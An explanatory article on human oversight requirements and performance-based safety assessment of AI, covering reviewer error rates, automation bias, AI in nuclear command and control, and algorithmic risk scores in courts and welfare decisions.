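# Human oversight requirements and performance-based safety assessment of AI-enabled systems

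## What a human reviewer adds, and how it can be measured

A human oversight requirement obliges a person to review, approve or be able to override what an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends or does. Such requirements appear in statutes and public pledges. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human overseers for the systems it classes as high-risk. The main alternative is performance-based assessment, in which a regulator sets a limit on harm, such as a maximum accident rate, and the whole system must stay under it. That system includes the AI and the people, other equipment and procedures that jointly produce the outcome. Some proposals apply this approach even to nuclear command.

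Oversight takes two basic forms. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, like a doctor who has to sign a prescription drafted by software. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in, like a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway.

Human oversight does not guarantee better decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. It reserves the word "effective" for oversight with a tangible, positive effect on results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It adds that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person carries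 the responsibility but lacks the means to prevent harm. A legislator may want a person involved for other reasons, such as having someone to answer for a decision or hear an appeal, and those reasons can stand even if the review catches nothing. But a rule defended on grounds of safety has to reduce harm, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Where a rule intervenes

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, applies while the firm acts and specifies the equipment to install or the steps to follow. A performance-based rule applies to the output. It might cap workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and leave the employer to decide how to stay below the cap. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to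 study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and usually keep records. The US Department of Agriculture imposed such a rule on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant has to find the points in its process where it can stop contamination, set a limit for each point and decide how often to check it.

A human oversight requirement is normally a prescriptive rule. It requires a person at a certain point in the process, and a firm complies by putting someone there, whatever the resulting error rate. If the rule also required evidence that the person catches errors, it would start to resemble a performance-based rule.

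The best type of rule depends on what a government can find out. Performance-based rules need an output, or a good proxy for it, that officials can measure at a tolerable cost. Prescriptive rules suit industries where firms operate alike and technology changes slowly, because the same safeguard then works for every firm. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for management-based rules is strongest where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ widely. But such rules can be weak. A Massachusetts law they describe required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to carry out the plans.

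Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI in general calls for management-based rules because its uses are so varied and change so fast. The human oversight they have in mind is continuous vigilance by a firm's managers and engineers, not a clerk approving each decision. But they accept that an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably face the same performance test as any other brake, whereas a general-purpose language model has too many uses for one test to cover. That reasoning suggests performance-based rules are most likely to work where an AI does one well-defined job and someone can count the results.

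### The residual error rate

Suppose that an AI gives an answer in every case, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that a reviewer can accept it or overturn it. Let e be the AI's error rate, m the share of AI errors that the reviewer misses, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The residual error rate, meaning the share of cases that still end in error after every check, is then

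e·m + (1 − e)·o

The term e·m covers the AI's errors that slip through. The term (1 − e)·o covers the errors that the reviewer adds. Without a reviewer the error rate is simply e, so review helps only if

e(1 − m) > (1 − e)·o

or in words, if the reviewer removes more errors than he or she introduces. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use the same sum, written as conditional probabilities, to model clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious features.

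An invented example shows how much the result depends on m. An AI handles 10,000 cases with e = 1%, so it gets 100 wrong and 9,900 right. With o = 0.5%, the reviewer turns about 50 of the correct results into errors.

| | AI errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer misses 10% of AI errors | 10 | about 50 | about 60 |
| Reviewer misses 60% of AI errors | 60 | about 50 | about 110 |

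The reviewer in the bottom row suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without checking enough. The system performs worse with this reviewer than with none. The break-even point is an m of just over 50%.

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is much easier to collect than m or o, but it can mislead. The biased reviewer overturns about 90 outputs, 40 of them rightly, which leaves 110 errors. Another reviewer might also overturn 90, all of them rightly, which would leave 10 errors. An auditor who looked only at the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart.

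As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to reduce the total number of errors. If e falls to 0.1%, the AI makes only 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches all ten but still overturns 0.5% of correct outputs leaves about 50 errors instead of 10. Strigini and colleagues show that, if people's reactions stay the same, no improvement in the machine can push the system's failure rate below the rate at which people fail when the machine has succeeded, which is o in the notation above.

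The formula counts all errors equally, but some usually do more harm than others. The biased reviewer prevents 40 errors and adds about 50, but if each prevented error would have done twice the harm of each added one, the review would still reduce total harm. A regulator can weight each kind of error by its harm, though choosing the weights is partly a moral judgement. Review may also change who is affected by errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that a medical aid could lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

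### Telling good outputs from bad

The phrase "automation bias" comes from a study of pilots in a simulated flight. Alberdi and colleagues describe that study and later laboratory experiments on students. The research distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite better evidence, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In the student experiments, the researchers told participants that the automated aid was imperfect and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Participants with the aid were also more likely to err than those who did the same task without it.

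Alberdi and colleagues think laziness is too simple an explanation for this bias. False alarms use up time and attention, so an operator may not finish searching the raw data. Operators who have learnt that there is almost never anything to find when the machine is silent will reasonably search less at those times. A clinician with a borderline case may wait for the software to mark something before calling the patient in. In their own research on breast screening, they found the bias alongside users' reported mistrust of the tool. Training people to stay alert may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

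Simply making reviewers more suspicious does not help either. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to oversight, separating a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones (sensitivity) from their general readiness to object (response bias). Suppose the biased reviewer in the example becomes readier to object, so that m falls from 60% to 30% while o rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The review now catches 30 more AI errors but spoils about 100 more correct outputs, so total errors rise to nearly 180.

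Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reach a similar result by a different method. They imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice, without being able to tell good advice from bad, and after rejecting advice has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right in 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55% of cases, which is worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they are right in 66% of cases, still below the 70% they would get by accepting all the advice. The combination does better than either alone only if the user is very discerning. A user who accepts 90% of good advice and 10% of bad reaches 68% even with a poor aid that is right just 55% of the time.

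There is some reason to doubt that overseers will usually be so discerning. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often build an AI because people make too many mistakes at a task, and then those same people become its overseers. But the paper also cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and a reviewer who is weaker on average can still be valuable if they fail on different cases from the AI. In Lehner and colleagues' example, if the aid and the unaided user fail independently, at least one of them has the right answer 88% of the time, though it is difficult to know which one.

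### Why working alone is a poor guide

The value of m depends only on the cases that the AI has got wrong, so testing reviewers by themselves on cases in general may give the wrong figure. The AI's errors are not a random sample of cases. If people also find those cases hard, a reviewer who misses, say, 10% of problems in general will miss a much larger share of them.

Strigini and colleagues give a numerical example, with invented but realistic values, for patients who have cancer. In the field, 90% of cases are easy and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cases and 41% of the difficult ones. When the software fails, the reader also fails in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. When the software succeeds, the reader fails in 14% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones. The reader's failure rate over all cases is 19%, but the rate among cases the software missed,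 calculated from the same figures, is about 46%, so using the overall rate for m would understate it by more than half.

An AI's advice also affects how well the reviewer performs. Strigini and colleagues note that someone who has just received wrong advice may not perform as well as someone who has received none, and radiologists have done markedly worse when an AI's suggestion was wrong. As reviewers get used to a tool, they may grow complacent or get better at spotting its failures. Improving the AI may also change m, because the remaining errors may be rarer and of a different kind. A measured value of m therefore applies only to one version of an AI with one group of users, and it needs checking after the system goes into service.

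To measure what a reviewer adds, somebody has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of cases. The sample must include cases in which the AI and the reviewer agreed, because those contain the errors the reviewer missed. Errors may also be scarce. At e = 1%, 10,000 cases yield only 100 on which to test the reviewer. Researchers can speed up the measurement by adding known hard cases, but the test then differs from ordinary work. Cancers make up less than 1% of the cases in ordinary breast screening and far more of those in a trial, and Strigini and colleagues warn that this difference may alter how readers behave.

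### How much a clean record proves

A reviewer who catches all 100 errors in a test could still have a miss rate m of 3%. If a failure has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication.

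The rule sets a hard limit on what testing can show about rare disasters. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the order of reliability required in nuclear process control, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use and be independent, because a million runs of nearly the same scenario provide far less evidence than a million independent ones.

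### A safe system with an unsafe part

Engineers have long dealt with this by relying less on any single component. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) considers what a nuclear plant would require before using a machine-learning program like one that controls the liquid level in a tank at a chemical plant. Engineers can limit the program's inputs and outputs so that they can test it for that one job, and separate safety systems can shut the process down if the level becomes unsafe. The safety claim may then rest on the conventional shutdown equipment rather than on the AI.

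Suppose, using invented figures, that the program lets the level rise dangerously on one day in 1,000, and the shutdown equipment fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows on about one day in ten million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million days without an overflow. Testing the parts separately would take only about 3,000 trouble-free days for the program and 30,000 successful shutdowns for the equipment. Mapping chains of failures and multiplying their probabilities is called probabilistic risk assessment. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that the failures are independent. If the program and the shutdown equipment read the same level gauge, one stuck gauge makes both fail, just as a case that confuses an AI may also confuse its reviewer.

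The principle behind such designs, stated in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), is that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, including people. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Where engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, they add another to compensate, such as a simple "guard" that checks the first component's behaviour while it runs and can itself be strongly assured. The developer presents this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A human reviewer can be one of the layers in that argument, in which case the developer must provide evidence about m and o, just as for the shutdown valve.

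Bye still wants to keep people in the control loop of a nuclear plant, because designers always make some assumptions that turn out false and somebody has to cope when they do. Bye is less sure that an operator who has only watched a screen for years will be able to cope.

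## Nuclear command and control

A state's nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of the sensors, communication links, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. So far, governments have dealt with AI in these systems almost entirely by promising that people will stay in control. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that such promises are not enough. It proposes that states agree on a maximum yearly probability of an accidental launch and keep the whole system below it, whatever mixture of AI, older machinery and people it contains.

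Saltini (2025) notes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that militaries have used rule-based programs in nuclear command and control since the Cold War, to guide missiles and to plan the logistics of launch orders. These programs follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Newer systems learn patterns from data, which makes them more flexible but less predictable. For example, an image-recognition model may detect an object that is not there. Saltini expects states to want the newer systems for sifting sensor data, spotting launch preparations in satellite images and comparing possible responses.

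Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, US early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3, but considers AI's spread through neighbouring systems, such as those that gather ordinary military intelligence, almost certain. Some of the disagreement may reflect different definitions of AI.

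### Pledges of human control

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" extends that promise to the stage where an AI's mistakes are most likely to enter, when people and machines are still working out what is happening. But Shanahan points out that the 2022 document does not mention AI, and that the US State Department dropped similar wording from the final version of its declaration on military AI. Russia has made no comparable statement, although Saltini finds a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should remain central.

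Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. This requirement applies after the president has decided, so it would still be met if a president ordered a strike because of a false warning and officers carried out the order by hand.

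In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six of the opponents have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, North Korea and Israel. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan,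 abstained.

The United States, France and the United Kingdom opposed the resolution although they had made the 2022 promise themselves and the preamble cites their statements. According to a January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the three governments complained that the text left out the benefits AI might bring to NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. The United States was also turning against international rules on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a wider resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024, because it feared a step towards centralised global control of the technology.

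Russia gave different reasons at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It called the initiative premature and said that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such discussions. It added that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways. Some states that voted in favour saw a similar gap, including Switzerland, which said at the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons.

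The Assembly placed the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a similar appeal at the end of their first review conference. They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

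### From a pledge to a ceiling

Saltini and Pan describe how an accident could happen while people remain in charge. Operators may trust an AI too much, or distrust it so much that they hesitate when speed is critical. The AI may work faster than anyone can supervise. An error may pass unnoticed from one connected system to another until it reaches the people who advise the leader. They therefore argue that a pledge of human control puts no upper limit on the probability of an accident and may create a false sense of security. They make the same criticism of a promise to exclude certain types of advanced AI.

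Saltini and Pan also think that fixed safeguards will soon be outdated, because nuclear-armed states have different doctrines and equipment and will use AI in different ways, and because new models will fail in ways that existing rules did not anticipate. They propose that states start with a broad goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapons being used, and then express it as a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Analysts would estimate the risk of each combination of AI and other components. If the estimate was too high, the state would have to remove some uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards. The United States and China would agree on the objectives first and then bring in other states.

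"Accidental" launches here include those that a leader orders deliberately in response to a false warning of attack. A pledge to keep humans in control does not rule out this kind of accident.

Saltini and Pan offer 1 in 10,000,000 as an illustration and do not derive it. If this figure applied to each state separately, and all nine nuclear-armed states met it, the combined risk would be a little under 1 in a million a year, or about 1 in 11,000 over a century. If each state ran a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year instead, the combined risk over a century would be nearly 1%.

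### How reactor regulators came to use numbers

The proposal borrows from US regulation of civil nuclear power. Under their original prescriptive rules, regulators required redundant safety features to guard against specific accidents they had foreseen, without explicitly considering how likely each accident was.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilities to reactor safety assessment. It used event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. The study combined estimates for each branch to calculate how often a chain of failures would release radioactive material.

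In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they believed the reactor had too much. Human operators were present throughout, but a misleading display led them to make the accident worse.

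The investigations that followed recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, expanded its research. In 1986 the Commission set a broad safety goal that nuclear power should not add significantly to the risks people already face. Its measurable benchmark was that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation. Regulators later turned to more practical measures, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. In 1995 the Commission issued a policy statement supporting wider use of probabilistic methods.

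Meanwhile the industry pressed for performance-based rules, which the Commission illustrates with a skydiver. In this example, the rule requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but does not specify whether the skydiver or an automatic device opens it. This flexibility became more valuable as companies proposed new kinds of reactor that made many of the old prescribed features irrelevant. Saltini and Pan expect AI to change command systems in a similar way.

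The Commission kept some of its older prescriptive requirements because regulators cannot always define a measurable outcome. It also kept defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. Risk models deal poorly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and an extra layer gives some protection when analysts have missed something. Saltini and Pan want to retain this principle for nuclear weapons too, though they note that early reactor regulation showed redundancy alone to be a poor guide. Without risk estimates, a regulator cannot tell which layers reduce risk most.

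The reactor model's benchmark for risk is difficult to transfer to nuclear command and control. The Commission could compare the danger from a plant with the ordinary risks of accident and cancer among people living nearby, but no ordinary risk provides a similar benchmark for nuclear war. Under the goal that AI should not increase the risk, a command system with AI would be compared with the same system without it, and analysts would have to estimate the risk of both.

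### A false alarm, step by step

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree for one type of accident, which begins when an AI in the early-warning system reports a threat that does not exist. Redundant systems may correct the report automatically. If they do not, human operators may find the error by checking the source data. If the operators also miss it, the false report becomes the basis for recommendations to strike.

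They give no numbers for the branches, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the AI produces a false report 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The redundant systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, and the operators then fail to catch it 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. This is already 100 times the ceiling in Saltini and Pan's example, and it comes from a single kind of initial fault. The analyst would still have to add the risks from all the others, such as a cyberattack or a faulty radar.

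If the operators come to trust the display and fail half the time, the risk rises to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000 a year, even though the machinery has not changed.

| Configuration | False reports a year | Redundancy fails | Operators fail | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert operators | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Operators who trust the display | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
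| No operator check | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Better AI, operators who trust the display | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |

Operators who trust the display halve the risk compared with having no check, but they leave it 5,000 times above the ceiling. In the bottom row, the AI gives only a tenth as many false reports, but the operators have become complacent as a result. This makes the system five times more dangerous than the original, which had a poorer AI but alert operators. All four configurations are compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human leader makes the final decision in each.

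### Numbers that nobody can observe

By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take about 30 million years without one. The roughly 80 years since 1945 show only that the worldwide rate is likely to be below about 1 in 27 a year, even if we assume that it has stayed constant. A much lower figure therefore has to come from a model. Reactor regulators also have to rely on a model, because the United States, with about 100 reactors running, would need some 30,000 years to confirm the 1986 benchmark by experience.

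The model's inputs are easier to test. If operators caught every false report in about 300 exercises, that would support a failure rate below 1 in 100. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing operators in conditions as close as possible to real use, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also wants evaluators to measure how often an AI invents information when given the kind of data it would handle in service, which may be highly secret. However, people who suspect that an alarm is an exercise may not behave as they would in a war. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no existing model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

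Multiplying the branch probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one fault can defeat several of them. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack got into the live US warning system and appeared on screens at several command posts at once, so the extra screens gave no protection. Officers discovered the error by checking the original satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. In the invented example, if one in ten of the faults that defeat the redundant systems also defeated the alert operators, perhaps because both rely on the same data feed, the yearly risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

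A yearly average can conceal another kind of dependence. People are more likely to believe a report of an attack when they already expect one. Suppose a state spends 1% of its time, or three to four days a year, in an acute crisis, during which a false report has a 5% chance of getting past both safeguards, compared with 1 in 10,000 at other times. Those few days would account for more than 80% of the total risk. RSIS warns of a further danger, that an adversary could tamper with an AI's training data in ways that stay hidden until a crisis. Failure rates measured in peacetime are a poor guide to the risk from such tampering.

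Reactor analysts faced some of these difficulties early on. In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The panel approved of the event-tree method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission said it did not consider the study's figure for overall risk reliable.

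Two months after that, the accident at Three Mile Island improved the study's reputation. The study had listed small leaks and operator error as major dangers when regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. A risk model can therefore help find weak points even when its final number is unreliable. For nuclear command, an event tree might show that two safeguards depend on the same sensor, or that most of the risk comes from a single use of AI, and engineers could act on that without knowing the total risk. Checking a system against a ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000 requires much more, because the estimate of total risk has to be roughly right.

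Saltini and Pan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that risk assessment has trouble with human and organisational failures, and they want research into the limits of each technique. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile because it would reveal how little a pledge of human control guarantees. This is a good reason to do the analysis, but it gives less support for adopting the ceiling. If analysts cannot distinguish 1 in 10,000,000 from 1 in 10,000, no state can show that it complies. The sensible response might then be to keep AI out of certain functions altogether, which would be a prescriptive rule.

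### Secrecy and verification

Saltini and Pan consider broad safety goals more practical than prescriptions, partly because prescriptions about software are hard to verify. Saltini raises the same problem with the existing pledges to keep humans in control. Even if every nuclear-armed state made one, outsiders would have no simple way to check compliance.

A numerical ceiling seems at least as hard to verify. To check the calculation, a rival would need the event trees, failure data and safeguard designs, which together would reveal the system's weak points. States keep most information about NC3 secret, and their systems differ. The US system alone has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An inspector would also have to examine systems outside NC3, since AI in an ordinary intelligence system can influence what leaders believe about an attack.

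Reactor operators must satisfy a regulator that can inspect their plants and withhold a licence, but no comparable authority oversees nuclear-armed states. These states also do not all have the same interest in a low limit on risk. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that a state that sees itself as strategically weaker may accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions.

Military planners want a command system that never launches by mistake but always works when leaders need it. Shanahan lists timely, secure and survivable communications among the requirements of US doctrine. A state could meet a limit on accidental launches with a warning system so cautious that it missed real attacks, but few governments would accept such a system. Each would have to decide how much of one danger to tolerate to reduce the other, and would be unlikely to tell its rivals what it had chosen.

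For these reasons the method may be easier to apply within one country than between rivals. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in the US nuclear forces. Several defence and nuclear agencies would write it, and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it together with US Strategic Command, which runs those forces. The assessors could see secret data that a foreign inspector probably could not, but Strategic Command would be helping to judge its own system.

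### The case for a firm rule

A rule that a person must decide whether to launch has some advantages over a ceiling. It is easy to understand, and leaders can adopt it immediately, whereas US reactor regulators took 20 years to get from the first major risk study to a general policy on using such studies. Shanahan wants detailed research into AI's indirect effects but regards automated launch authority as a danger that states already understand and can prohibit relatively easily. A public commitment may also calm fears, since the mere perception that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. But it can do so only if other states believe it, and verification is as weak here as elsewhere.

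The estimates are uncertain, which is another reason for a firm rule. If a ceiling were the only requirement, a government could defend a fully automatic launch system with a low enough estimate, and an error in the model could then be catastrophic. A ban would guard against such an error. Saltini and Pan do not suggest that either the ban or the ceiling replace the other. They recommend that the United States and China build on their commitment to human control, and they also support defence in depth, which could include a compulsory human decision as one of several layers.

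Some supporters of human control also have reasons that do not depend on accident rates. Shanahan believes that a decision to launch nuclear weapons must remain a distinctly human responsibility. Someone who holds this view could reject an automatic system even if it were provably safer.

### What Petrov's decision shows

The best-known example of a person stopping a false nuclear alarm is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radar had detected nothing. The likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight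 reflecting off high clouds.

The incident shows that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed, even under extreme pressure. It also suggests that such a person needs what Petrov had: knowledge of the equipment's weaknesses, a separate source of evidence, and an idea of what an attack should look like that did not come from the satellites. In terms of the event tree, his check was at least partly independent of the failure that caused the alarm.

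It does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his report was one step in a longer process. More senior officers and political leaders would have had to believe the warning and then decide to retaliate, and we can't know whether they would have.

One success also does not show how often operators succeed. An operator who failed 95% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting a single case right. Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack if they had been on duty. Any of them would have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop, so the rule cannot explain why the warning went no further. The explanation depends on which operator was on duty and what he knew.

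### Would a leader defer to an AI?

Official statements partly support the view that no leader would let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war, and that concern about AI in nuclear command and control is therefore exaggerated. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

In the event tree, the leader's judgement would be one more branch. Suppose a leader who receives a false warning and a recommendation to strike orders a launch in 1 case out of 100. With alert operators, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000,000, the ceiling in Saltini and Pan's example. With operators who trust the display, meeting that ceiling would require the leader to be wrong no more than once in 5,000 such warnings. Nobody has the evidence to say whether a leader would be that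 reliable. Research on automation bias has studied people such as pilots, students and clinicians. A president facing a decision that could kill millions may well be more sceptical, but would also have almost no experience of real warnings.

Leaders can also rely on an AI without realising it. A warning may reach them as an assessment from their own staff, with no sign that software selected the images or drafted part of the analysis. Shanahan considers this one of the main dangers, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Some scenarios would leave a leader only minutes to decide. Shanahan wants US officials to require explicit disclosure whenever staff have used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear planning.

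## Risk scores in courts, welfare offices and child protection

False nuclear alarms are too rare to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Courts, benefits offices and child-protection agencies use software in thousands of decisions a year, so researchers can compare the software's advice with officials' decisions. Much of this software gives an official a risk score before they decide. The score estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or a child is to be taken into care.

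### What the policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Most of these also let the person affected ask for a human review afterwards, as European data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input.

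Green thinks the first group, the bans on "solely" automated decisions, is the weakest. An agency can escape such a ban by having a clerk approve every output. In courts and child protection, a person usually makes the final decision anyway, so the ban changes nothing. The documents that require "meaningful" input are more demanding, but none defines the word. Together they suggest that reviewers should have the authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the other evidence. Green objects that most people who already have this authority use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that automation bias persists even after training.

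Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. The first is that most research suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. The second follows from the first, because requiring a safeguard that does not work makes a poor tool look acceptable and shifts blame from the people who bought the tool to the people who use it. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed careless investigators. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

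Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score, COMPAS, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and a score that does so needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

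Under some guidance, a decision counts as automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This amounts to a minimum override rate, which does not measure whether the overrides are correct. Green argues that an agency should repair or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overriding.

### People with and without a score

Some of Green's evidence comes from online experiments Green ran with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 members of the public and gave each of them profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw estimates from a risk tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in US courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the outcome in each case.

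Each estimate received a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Among defendants who kept to the terms, the false positive rate is the share whom the participant or tool had rated as likely to break them.

| | Average score | False positive rate |
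|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the tool's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool made people more accurate, but they would have done better by copying its estimates. Only about 24% of those who saw the estimates beat the tool. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinion of the tool's accuracy was unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own would have been, its upward influence on their estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones.

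None of the three did very well. Answering 50% every time would score 0.75. About 30% of all the released defendants in the data broke the terms of their release, so answering 30% every time would score about 0.79 across that whole group, roughly what people achieved with the tool's help.

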